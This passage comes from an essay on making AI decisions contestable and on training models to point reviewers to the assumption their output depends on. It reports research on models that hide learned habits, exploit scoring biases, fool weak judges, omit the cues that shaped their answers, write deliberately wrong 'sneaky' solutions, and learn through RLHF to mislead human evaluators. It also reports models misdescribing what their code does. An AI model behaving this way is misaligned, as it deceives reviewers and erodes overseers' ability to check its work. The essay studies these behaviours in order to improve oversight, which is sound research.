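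What she can argue depends on the explanation. If the lender tells her only that career breaks were the reason, she can offer evidence about her own break, but she can also object that the rule penalises parents if she is shown how it defines continuous employment. A lender could comply with Regulation B by giving only "career breaks" as the reason, without revealing the assumption she would most want to dispute. A pointer would read, "This refusal assumes that parental leave interrupts continuous employment."

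Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define contestability as a property that lets the people affected challenge, scrutinise and influence a system's decisions, now or in future. An explanation only has to help someone understand. A contestable decision also has to give that person something they can do about it. Their formal definition has two levels:

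- Explanations are contestable if, for every decision and every person concerned, there is an explanation that leads to an action this person is able to take.
- The system is contestable if successful challenges can correct a decision or change how the system works.

The first condition is demanding because it takes each person's abilities into account, so it would rule out a notice that only a lawyer could use. The second is weaker than it looks. Its formula requires only that each person could succeed on at least one input, so a system could meet it while ignoring nearly every objection.

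Moreira and colleagues then combine both levels and the success rate of the group whose challenges succeed least often into a score. Including that rate discourages designers from neglecting one group. But a lender that makes very few mistakes would have few successful challenges, so it could score worse than a careless one.

By these standards, the EU's appeal system for moderation is only partly contestable. Users get reasons and somewhere to send objections, but the decisions of Appeals Centre Europe do not bind the platforms, and platforms do not consistently report whether they have followed them. Even a perfectly worded statement of reasons would not fix that. In the customs case, by contrast, a court could order the lower duty rate.

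Definitions of contestability are easier to find than experiments on whether it improves decisions. Leofante and colleagues cite a study by Yurrita and colleagues in which the ability to contest a decision affected how fair people thought the AI was. That effect doesn't show that decisions improved, because people can feel better about a process that corrects no more errors than before.

### Arguments with numbers attached

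One line of research tries to build the challenge into the model's decision procedure. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had language models judge whether claims are true. In a simple version, the method works like this:

1. The model receives a claim, such as "These figures are dolls".
2. It writes an argument for the claim and an argument against it.
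3. It gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1.
4. A fixed formula combines the strengths into a score for the claim.
5. The system accepts the claim if the score is above 0.5.

The model can also write arguments about its arguments, which produces a tree. The formula then works upwards from the ends of the branches.

One such formula is the DF-QuAD rule. The claim starts with a base score, often 0.5, meaning that the system favours neither side. The arguments then move it up or down:

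- If support is at least as strong as attack: score = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)
- If attack is stronger: score = base − base × (attack − support)

In the customs case, the supporting argument might be that the figures have human heads, arms and torsos. The attacking argument might be that the notes to the toy heading cover creatures with mostly human bodies. If their strengths are 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70, so the system classifies the figures as dolls.

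A reviewer who reads "only" as "exclusively", as Barzilay did, would find the supporting argument very weak, because a human torso doesn't show that a figure represents only a human being. Lowering the argument's strength to 0.1 gives 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.35, so the figures are classified as toys. With a base of 0.5, the verdict changes whenever the supporting argument is weaker than the attacking one, so the reviewer only has to decide which is stronger.

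Freedman and colleagues also define formal properties that a contestable system should have. One natural requirement is that a challenge should never move the score in the wrong direction. In the simple version above, strengthening a supporting argument can never lower the claim's score, and strengthening an attacking argument can never raise it. The formula guarantees this whichever model supplies the numbers. An ordinary chatbot comes with no such guarantee, since it may respond to an objection to one of its reasons by giving the same verdict with a new reason.

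The method was about as accurate as other ways of prompting the same models, such as asking them to reason step by step, so its main attraction is that people can challenge the result. But Freedman and colleagues assessed this with formal properties, which can't show whether reviewers would find the right argument to change.

### Using the formula to choose a pointer

Because the formula is fixed, a program could find the decisive argument by removing each argument in turn and recalculating the score. This is the intervention test, and here it takes a fraction of a second. With one argument on each side, removing the supporting argument lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.30, so the program would point the reviewer to that argument. Nobody seems to have tested this as a way of directing reviewers.

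DF-QuAD combines several arguments on the same side by subtracting each one's strength from 1, multiplying the results, and subtracting that product from 1. Two supporting arguments with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8, the same support as before. Removing the first leaves a score of 0.55, and removing the second leaves 0.60. The figures remain dolls either way, so neither argument is decisive, and the program would correctly report that either is enough without the other.

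However, the formula treats the arguments as separate pieces of evidence even when they aren't. Suppose the attacking argument has a strength of 0.8 and the only supporting argument has 0.5, which gives a score of 0.35. If the model repeats the supporting argument in three different wordings, their combined strength becomes 0.875 and the score rises to 0.54, which changes the verdict without any new evidence. The removal test would also mislead, because removing any one of the copies lowers the combined strength to 0.75 and the score to 0.475, so the program would report each copy as decisive. With a fourth copy, it would report that none of them is. Somebody would have to merge the duplicates before the scores are calculated.

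Correcting one case also doesn't change the next one. If the same importer brings in a hundred other figures with claws, a reviewer may have to mark down the same argument a hundred times. ArgEval, a 2026 extension of this approach, builds a general set of arguments for each possible decision and applies it to individual cases, so correcting the shared arguments also changes future decisions. The developers tested it on recommending treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and report that its guidance was in line with clinical practice.

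For the customs service, this would mean settling the meaning of "only" once. A good correction would help far more than one limited to a single shipment, but a bad one would affect every later shipment. The loan applicant's objection to the rule about career breaks also applies beyond a single case. An organisation would probably want several people to approve such a change.

### The model still supplies the numbers

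There is more reason to consider an argumentative model's explanation faithful than one that a model gives after it has answered, because anyone can put the stated strengths into the formula and get the same verdict. If the supporting argument has a strength of 0.8, that number helped produce the answer "dolls".

The formula doesn't show why the model chose 0.8. The model might have weighed the wording of the tariff carefully, or it might have favoured "dolls" from the start and picked numbers to match. The calculation would be the same either way. The formula therefore leaves open whether the model's stated reasons match its real ones, though that question now applies to the strengths instead of the verdict.

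Reviewers have a similar problem when they change a number. Anyone who can set the strengths freely can produce any verdict, so a reviewer who lowers 0.8 to 0.1 should have to give grounds, as Leofante and colleagues require. In the customs case, the reviewer could cite the notes to the toy heading, which a colleague could read. In a choice like the one between two measures of farm productivity, the reviewer might have nothing to cite, and there would be only the reviewer's number and the model's to compare.

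The model also generates the arguments, so it can leave one out. If it omits the notes to the toy heading, the reviewer sees a score of 0.90 and a single supporting argument with a strength of 0.8. Adding the missing argument with a strength of 0.9 would lower the score to 0.45 and reverse the verdict. The system makes that correction easy, but only for a reviewer who already knows about the notes.

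## Can models tell which assumption their output depends on?

If a reviewer doesn't know the tariff, a pointer helps only if the model can find the right assumption itself. The model might fail to state that assumption, or it might state one that didn't affect its answer. Researchers have tested for these two failures separately.

### Predicting what happens without help

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked models to write code that predicts risk from past records. In one of their three settings, a child protection hotline decides which calls to investigate, and the families it investigates also get services such as counselling and home visits. The hotline needs to know how likely a child is to be reported again within six months if the hotline does nothing.

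Past records don't directly show the risk a child faces without help, because the services may have worked. In an invented example, the hotline investigated 50 of 100 children with identical records. Five of those 50 had another report within six months, compared with 15 of the 50 it left alone. A program trained on all 100 would put the risk at 20%, although children who get no help face a risk of 30%. One remedy is to train the program only on the 50 children the hotline left alone.

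That remedy assumes that, among children whose records look the same, those the hotline investigated would have faced the same risk without help as those it left alone. Statisticians call this assumption conditional ignorability. It would fail if hotline workers heard fear in some callers' voices, investigated those calls more often, and had nowhere to record what they heard. If 25 of the 50 investigated children would have had another report without help, the true risk for the whole group is 40%, but the remedy still gives 30%. Nobody could find this error from the records alone, but someone who has worked on the hotline might spot it at once, so the assumption is a good candidate for a pointer.

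The other two settings have the same structure. In one, the code had to predict what patients' healthcare would cost without a support programme, and in the other, it had to predict what people would earn without job training. Zhang and Coston tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September, using seven prompts that ranged from no guidance to a full specification. Each model answered each prompt 30 times per dataset. Another model scored the answers, and one of the researchers checked samples by hand.

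### Correct code without the assumption

One prompt told the models to train only on people who had received no help, and nearly every response did so correctly. But only 2.4% of the correct responses from the first six models named an assumption that the method requires. For the five newer models, the figure was 21.1%. The test was lenient because a response passed if it named one required assumption, even without discussing whether that assumption was likely to hold.

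The table shows how often each newer model passed. For the last column, the prompt included an explanation that help may affect outcomes but let the model choose the method.

| Model | Child welfare, told the method | Healthcare, told the method | Employment, told the method | All settings, model chose the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 73% |
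| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 97% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 38% |

Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always named an assumption in the child welfare setting and rarely did in healthcare, although the method and its assumptions were the same. A model's results in one field are therefore weak evidence of how it will do in another.

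The five models could evidently identify such an assumption, because together they named one in 72% of the responses where they chose a relevant method themselves. Perhaps models treat an instruction as settled and don't examine what it relies on. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in other ways. If it is right, models will tend to omit the assumption when a person's instruction is the source of the error. For example, a model told to classify the X-Men figures under the doll heading might do so without mentioning the word "only".

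### Admitting a problem without fixing it

Without guidance, the first six models used a suitable method in none of their responses on child welfare or healthcare, and in 20% of those on employment. The newer models did so in 23% of responses on child welfare, 2% on healthcare and 78% on employment. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better there because researchers have written a lot about the employment dataset, and the models may have learned from that work.

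The newer models often described the problem in prose but then wrote code that didn't deal with it. This happened in 57% of their child welfare responses, 40% in healthcare and 14% in employment. About two thirds of these responses also included a warning that the predictions did not represent outcomes without help. Such a warning is close to a pointer, because it shows the reviewer what is wrong and roughly where.

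In some responses, the model did the reverse and claimed to predict the right outcome when its code predicted a different one. These misleading claims were most common among the first six models when the prompt described the setting in plain words, at 8.1% of responses. The newer models made 2 such claims in 1,350 responses. A reviewer with an older model would have to read the code to check whether the claim was true.

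Zhang and Coston also asked the first six models afterwards how confident they were that the choice of training records in their child welfare code avoided distortion from the services some children had received. A model could reply that its approach didn't try to avoid the distortion. The models gave that reply for 306 of the 410 responses with unsuitable code, so a direct question exposed about three quarters of the failures. They also gave it for 104 of the 830 responses with suitable code. However, in 331 of 1,260 cases, a model gave this reply when asked for a percentage but chose a level of confidence when asked to pick from a list. The question also identified the choice to examine, a hint that a model writing a pointer wouldn't get.

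### Noticing that an assumption is false

Naming an assumption is easier than recognising that it doesn't hold. Nesta's *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* describes how the British research foundation gave AI agents analyses that its staff had already done. One used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome for a group that received a programme with the change for a group that didn't. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the programme.

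Nesta's analysts had concluded that core assumptions of their model were violated. The agent did not reach that conclusion in any run, even when its model and estimates were nearly identical to theirs. It raised concerns in some runs, but in most it presented the results as reassuring and inconclusive. Nesta first used Claude Opus 4.6 and later saw no change with Claude Fable 5.

Naming the assumption could still have helped, because a model can name an assumption without detecting that it is false. A line such as "This estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend" would have shown an analyst what to check. But a model that detects no problem with an assumption may rank it low and name a different one.

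In another of Nesta's tasks, agents had to combine years of spreadsheets into one dataset, but the reporting method had changed partway through. With a prompt to handle any such changes as appropriate, no run produced a comparable series. About 20% of runs succeeded when the prompt included the year of the change, and all succeeded when it described what had changed. In both studies, the agents did well after someone had told them about the problem, but a reviewer would want the pointer to identify it.

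### Asking for the missing fact

A conclusion can also depend on a fact that nobody has looked up yet. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether a model can tell which fact that is. They gave Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, synthetic patient records with some findings hidden. The model could make a diagnosis, pass the patient to a doctor or ask for more information. If it asked, it chose one question from a list and received the answer from the patient's full record. Yang and Wu then repeated the case with a question drawn at random from the same list.

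Across 105 cases, the model made 71 diagnoses after asking a question it had chosen, 46 of them correct, and 60 after a random question, 40 of them correct. It therefore made 11 more diagnoses with its own question, six correct and five wrong. These differences are too small to be conclusive.

The model also often failed to recognise when it had all the available information. With every finding visible, it still asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for a Gemini model and 2% for a GPT model. Yang and Wu compared chosen and random questions only for Qwen, so a stronger model might choose better. Still, the result suggests that a study of pointers should compare checking the named assumption with checking a randomly chosen one. Reviewers might feel readier to decide after checking the named assumption without being right more often, and the study could not detect this without that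 comparison.

### Planting a cue

To find out whether a stated reason really produced an answer, researchers need to know the true cause in advance. The usual approach is to plant one:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a different answer, for example a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, check whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the cue.

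Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answer 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

Young's keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Reviewers mostly read final answers, so they would usually miss it. The gap also means that the chain of thought may contain material for a better pointer than the one in the answer.

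These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the model that scores the professor cue checks for any reference to a professor, an academic authority or Stanford. The model being tested could pass by mentioning the professor and then giving other reasons for choosing C. Young notes that overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when the same cases were scored in three ways.

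*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any explanation leaves something out, so a model might omit the hint and still accurately report the other steps that led to its answer. A low score shows that the account is incomplete, not that everything in it is false. Omitting the cause that changed the answer is more serious in a pointer than in a long explanation, because a pointer has room for only one item.

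### When the cue arrives in an email

AI agents also read emails, notes and web pages, any of which can influence their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted cues about a user's preferences in such material. In one task, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue revealed the user's politics. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. It could be a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

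Among answers that agreed with the user's preference, Gema and colleagues counted how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to that preference, rather than just mentioning it. All 15 open-weight models stated such a decision less often when the cue to the preference came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also did so less often when they had to infer the preference.

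Some of these answers may have agreed with the user by coincidence, in which case the model had no tailoring to report. If cues from tools influenced fewer answers, more of the matches would be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue.

They also tried an instruction that told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. The gap in unreported tailoring between cues in the user's message and cues from a tool narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models disclosed less about cues in the user's message. Organisations therefore can't assume that asking a model what its answer depends on will produce a more complete account.

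### Finding the sentence that changes the answer

Planted cues test only causes that a researcher thought of beforehand. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for causes in the model's own reasoning. They cut off a chain of thought just before a given sentence and let the model finish it 100 times. Then they did the same with the sentence left in. If the two sets of final answers differed, the sentence mattered. They discarded continuations in which the model wrote a similar sentence again. This method applies the intervention test to the model's reasoning instead of its finished argument.

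They measured the difference between the two sets of answers with a quantity called the KL divergence. For each possible answer, P is its share of the final answers without the sentence and Q is its share with the sentence:

importance = sum over all answers of P × ln(P / Q)

Suppose a problem has two possible answers, 19 and 20. The model answers 19 in 30% of continuations without the sentence and in 90% with it. The sentence's importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. If the sentence didn't change these percentages, its importance would be 0.

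In one of their problems, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because leading zeros don't count and the first 6 is 110 in binary. In the thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of answering correctly rose sharply. The researchers missed this turning point when they instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, because it had not yet done the calculation.

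Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step generally had more influence than calculations, which often just carried out a plan the model had made. A reviewer pointed to a calculation could therefore miss the earlier decision behind it. Similarly, in the farming trial, the earlier choices of method largely determined the recommendation.

The method needs a lot of computation. The chains of thought averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in one would take about 14,400 continuations. The test was also small, as the main results come from one model and ten maths problems. Two other measures, based on the model's internal attention to earlier sentences, correlated only weakly with the resampling results (about 0.2). As with the repeated basketball forecasts, resampling can't detect an assumption that the model makes every time.

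### Training models to describe themselves

Asking the model would take much less compute than generating thousands of continuations, if its answers were reliable. Some evidence suggests that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that a model could predict its own answer to a given input better than another model could, as described in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026). In 2025, Li and colleagues asked a model to predict how it would answer a question if the cue were absent. A model that can do this reliably could tell a reviewer whether the cue affected its answer.

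Plunkett and colleagues went further in 2025 and trained models to report the preferences behind their choices, for instance between imaginary flats. A model might report how much floor space counted compared with price. To train a model this way, researchers must already know its true preferences, and nobody has a comparable record of how a model weighed the words of a tariff heading.

Other researchers work with a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activations and showed that models can detect and identify it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language.

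Shenoy and colleagues trained models to report their learned habits. They made hundreds of copies of a model and gave each a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. Then they trained one small add-on, the introspection adapter, that makes each copy describe its habit when asked. They hoped the adapter would also work on copies with habits left out of its training.

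The adapter partly worked on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden habits they were trained not to admit. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right, so both figures would be lower with a single guess. Larger models also gave better reports. In one comparison on habits similar to those in training, accuracy rose from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for one more than twenty times its size.

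The adapter also produced many false reports, often of habits from its training. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated scoring system, it brought out 16 of 52 specific habits but never their underlying aim of getting high scores. A reviewer given such a report could check a habit and miss the aim behind it.

More importantly for pointers, an introspection adapter reports what a model tends to do. A customs office deciding whether to buy a model might find it useful to learn that the model tends to read tariff headings broadly. But the reviewer with the X-Men file needs to know whether that tendency determined this classification.

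Hase and Potts trained models to explain individual answers with reasoning from which another model could predict how the answer would change if the input changed. With planted cues, this raised their main score by 35 points. The score combines how often the second model detects a cue's influence with how often it avoids false alarms. For more general changes to the question, the second model's predictions became only 2 percentage points more accurate. The gains also didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer. Reporting a particular kind of influence seems much easier to learn than giving a good general account of an answer.

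### What caused the answer and what justifies it

Suppose the file on the X-Men figures contains an email in which a supervisor calls them dolls, and the model changes its answer from toys to dolls because of it. For the new answer to be correct, a figure with claws must be able to represent "only" a human being. A faithful account of the model's behaviour would include the email, but the customs reviewer needs to know which reading of "only" the answer assumes, because investigating the email would not help them interpret the tariff.

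An auditor deciding whether the model is fit to handle thousands of other files needs to know about the email, because the model may defer to supervisors in those files too. The auditor can test this by removing the email and rerunning the model. The reviewer can test the reading of "only" without access to the model, by reversing that reading and working through the argument.

Nesta found a case in which the cause of an output differed from the assumption that would justify it. Agents working in the programming language R reported effects on individuals, while those working in Python reported effects across the population. Nesta attributes the difference to the most popular software libraries in each language. An auditor needs that explanation, but a reviewer of one of these analyses needs to check its assumption that the research question is about individuals, or about the population.

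A model can also describe its work accurately when the work is wrong. In Zhang and Coston's child welfare setting, the newer models without guidance described their code accurately in 149 of 150 responses, according to the scoring model, but only 34 of the 150 used a suitable method. Describing code is easier than describing what happened inside a model, so this doesn't show that the models understood their own computations. Hase and Potts similarly note that their training doesn't discourage a model from relying on a cue, so a trained model may still defer to the Stanford professor and say so.

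A pointer can name the right assumption even if the model reached its answer some other way. For reviewers who check whether an output is correct, the low scores on planted cues therefore matter less than the 2.4% and 21.1% in Zhang and Coston's study. Sometimes the assumption to check is also the one that produced the answer. In the base-16 problem, the assumption that every digit takes four binary digits led the model to 20, and it was also the one to check.

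Knowing the cause can still help a reviewer decide how much to check. If the model called the figures toys until it read the supervisor's email, its legal argument for dolls was probably weak. The reviewer would have to read the notes to the toy heading either way, but would now have more reason to.

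## How could a model be trained to name the decisive assumption?

Newer models can often name an assumption their method relies on, but they tend to leave it out when a user has told them which method to use. Training might correct this. Researchers have already trained models to criticise answers, to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow, and to report their own shortcuts. Training a model to name the decisive assumption could draw on all three approaches.

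### Learning to write critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. The models learned to imitate critiques that people had written of model-produced summaries. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it took place inside the video game Minecraft, and the critique was that the setting was a video game.

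In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people who saw model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people spotted the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. But they saw eight critiques for each summary, and evaluating a summary took only about ten minutes. A model that names the decisive assumption has to help with a single item, on work the reviewer can't finish checking.

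The models were also better at recognising that a summary had a flaw than at stating what the flaw was, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. A model trained only to judge whether its output is wrong may therefore do little to help a reviewer who needs to know where to look.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, went beyond imitation with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviewed code:

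1. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. They rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bugs were.
3. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings.
4. They trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model would rate highly.

Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters who didn't know of a bug agreed less often about which critique was best. People who rate pointers would also agree less often if they didn't know which assumption was false.

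CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers also ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. Part of this difference may be because CriticGPT reported problems in the worse answers.

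Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. A model that can name only one assumption gives up most of the coverage that comes from making more claims, so it matters more which assumption it names.

### Rewarding a critique for its effect

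Human ratings are slow to collect, and a critique can earn a good rating by sounding right. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a critic when a fixed model corrected its code after reading the critique. This method needed no human ratings and raised the share of programs that passed their tests. A similar reward for a model that names the decisive assumption would depend on what a reviewer decides after reading the model's output.

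Such indirect rewards can teach the wrong thing. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a critic whose critiques became more useful for revising answers while its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly improved. The paper therefore splits training into two stages. A model may also fix its answer despite a vague or irrelevant critique, so *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique itself is relevant and useful. In the customs case, a reviewer told to "check the classification carefully" might happen to open the notes to the toy heading, and a reward based only on the decision would give the vague pointer full credit.

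Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, trained a small model to review machine-learning papers. They count a criticism as good if its own premises are correct and it casts at least moderate doubt on a main claim of the paper or the central evidence for it. The second condition is close to the definition of a decisive assumption. The reward combines precision, the share of the model's criticisms that are good, with recall, the share of the known good criticisms that the model finds. The combination, called F1, is low if either part is low. The researchers also tried removing parts of the reward:

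| Reward used in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No credit for finding known criticisms | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No check that a criticism's premises are correct | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |

The model made fairly reliable criticisms but missed nearly all others when it received no credit for finding known ones. Without the check on premises, it found as many known criticisms as before but also made many bad ones. Training a model to give pointers could produce either result.

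On this measure, the trained model beat Claude Opus 5, a much larger model, by 6 points. Its score on reviewing legal contracts also rose from 13.8 to 20.1, although it had trained only on papers. This suggests that learning to give pointers in one field could make a model somewhat better in another, but 20.1 is still a low score.

### A helpful solver, a sneaky one and a small verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how to make a model's work easier to check. They first trained a model to solve school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than solutions from before the training.

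A large model, the prover, then plays a game with a much smaller model, the verifier. The prover earns a reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The two models train in alternating rounds, and the verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, including the sneaky ones from earlier rounds.

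In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the average for that problem. For example, a helpful prover's solution that scores 1.5 above average gets a reward of 1.5 if it is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong. Any solution that scores below average gets −1. In the sneaky role, the rewards for right and wrong solutions are swapped.

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as those from before training and were correct more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained for correctness alone, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot, but this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

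Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. People then showed no significant improvement in judging the solutions, though this result, too, comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

They also proved a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover can be any fixed rule that maps problems to solutions. The game then has an equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover is always correct and convincing and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. Real language models can't follow every possible rule, and training may not reach the equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the experimental results.

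The sneaky role could supply difficult practice cases for a simulated reviewer. A model in that role would write a wrong classification with a pointer that leads away from the error, and the reviewer would learn not to approve an output just because the named assumption is sound.

### Confessions

Training gives a model an incentive to hide a weakness in its work if admitting it lowers the model's reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment designed to remove that incentive. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, the researchers asked it for a separate report called a confession. The confession listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it followed each one, and noted any uncertainties or "tough judgement calls". Another model scored the confession for honesty, and that score never affected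 the reward for the answer.

In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but didn't get the counts right, and it admitted in its confession that it had failed.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations it didn't confess would be higher. For example, if it had misbehaved in 40% of responses, it would have hidden or missed 11% of its violations.

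The researchers also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model's answers got worse by a stronger evaluator's standard, while its confessions became more accurate. Admitting that it had fooled the judge was apparently an easier way to earn the confession reward than making up a false account.

Most of the missing confessions came from models that were confused or hadn't noticed their mistake, which limits how much confessions can help a reviewer. A model that sincerely reads "only" in the doll heading as "mostly" has nothing to confess. It could still list that reading as a judgment call, but the list doesn't show which judgment call most needs checking, and the 4.4% figure measures broken instructions, not judgment calls left off the list.

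### A possible training procedure

The following procedure is a design that nobody has tested. It combines the intervention test with parts of the methods above.

1. Collect finished outputs whose correct conclusions are known, such as tariff classifications that a court has settled. Add altered copies in which an expert has planted an error and recorded the false assumption.
2. Ask several models to list the assumptions in each output, including unstated ones, and merge duplicates.
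3. For each assumption, write a specific alternative and have a model redo the work with only that assumption changed. Repeat this several times, because answers vary. If the conclusion usually changes, label the assumption as one the conclusion depends on.
4. Rank these assumptions by the value of checking them, using the known errors to estimate how often each kind of assumption is false and how often reviewers notice.
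5. Train the model to name the top assumption and its alternative. If the top assumption accounts for too little of the risk, train the model to say that no single assumption stands out.
6. Give the output and the pointer to a reviewer who can make one check. Reward the model according to how accurately the reviewer then judges the output.

The labels would require a lot of computation. With twelve assumptions and five repetitions of each test, one output needs 60 reruns. Testing every pair of assumptions would add 330 reruns, but would find assumptions that matter only in combination. A developer would probably test pairs for only a small sample of outputs.

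The labels would also contain mistakes. The model that does the reruns may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the output, and an assumption missing from every list would never get a label. The planted errors help because an expert already knows which assumption is false and what the correct conclusion is. The last step also helps because its reward depends on the reviewer's decision rather than the labels.

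To calculate that reward, the reviewer could state a probability *p* that the conclusion is correct:

reward = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the conclusion is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has wrongly classified the X-Men figures as dolls. A reviewer who is told to check the word "only" reads the notes to the toy heading and puts the chance that "dolls" is right at 10%, so the reward is 0.99. A reviewer who is told to check the figures' height measures them, finds nothing wrong and puts the chance at 85%, so the reward is about 0.28. If reviewers' pay depends on the same formula, they also have a reason to answer honestly, because on average they score best by stating the probability they believe.

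As in *Weak Critics*, the model should receive this reward only if its pointer also passes a relevance check. Here, the named assumption would have to be one that changed the conclusion in the reruns. Otherwise, the model could be rewarded for a vague pointer because the reviewer got lucky.

### Why not reward approval?

Rewarding the model whenever the reviewer approves its output would be easier, because nobody would need to know the correct answer, but it can teach the model to mislead the reviewer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with rewards that imitated human judgments, then asked people to evaluate the models' outputs. People had three minutes for an answer about a long text and ten minutes for a program.

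After training, people's approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and 14 points for programs, but the models were correct barely more often. People also became worse at spotting errors. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The programming model learned to write code that passed all the evaluators' tests but was partly wrong. The evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

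A model rewarded for approval could similarly learn to point reviewers to things that are easy to check and almost always fine. The table shows what each reward would teach a model that has wrongly classified the figures as dolls.

| Assumption named | What the reviewer finds | Decision | Approval reward | Accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A figure with claws still represents "only" a human being | The notes suggest otherwise | Reject | 0 | 1 |
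| The figures are no taller than 33 cm | They are not | Approve | 1 | 0 |

If the classification were right and the reviewer approved it, both rewards would be 1. The rewards therefore conflict exactly when the output is wrong, which is when the reviewer most needs help. But the accuracy reward needs known answers, so it may be hard to use for forecasts or policy recommendations.

### How an accuracy reward could fail

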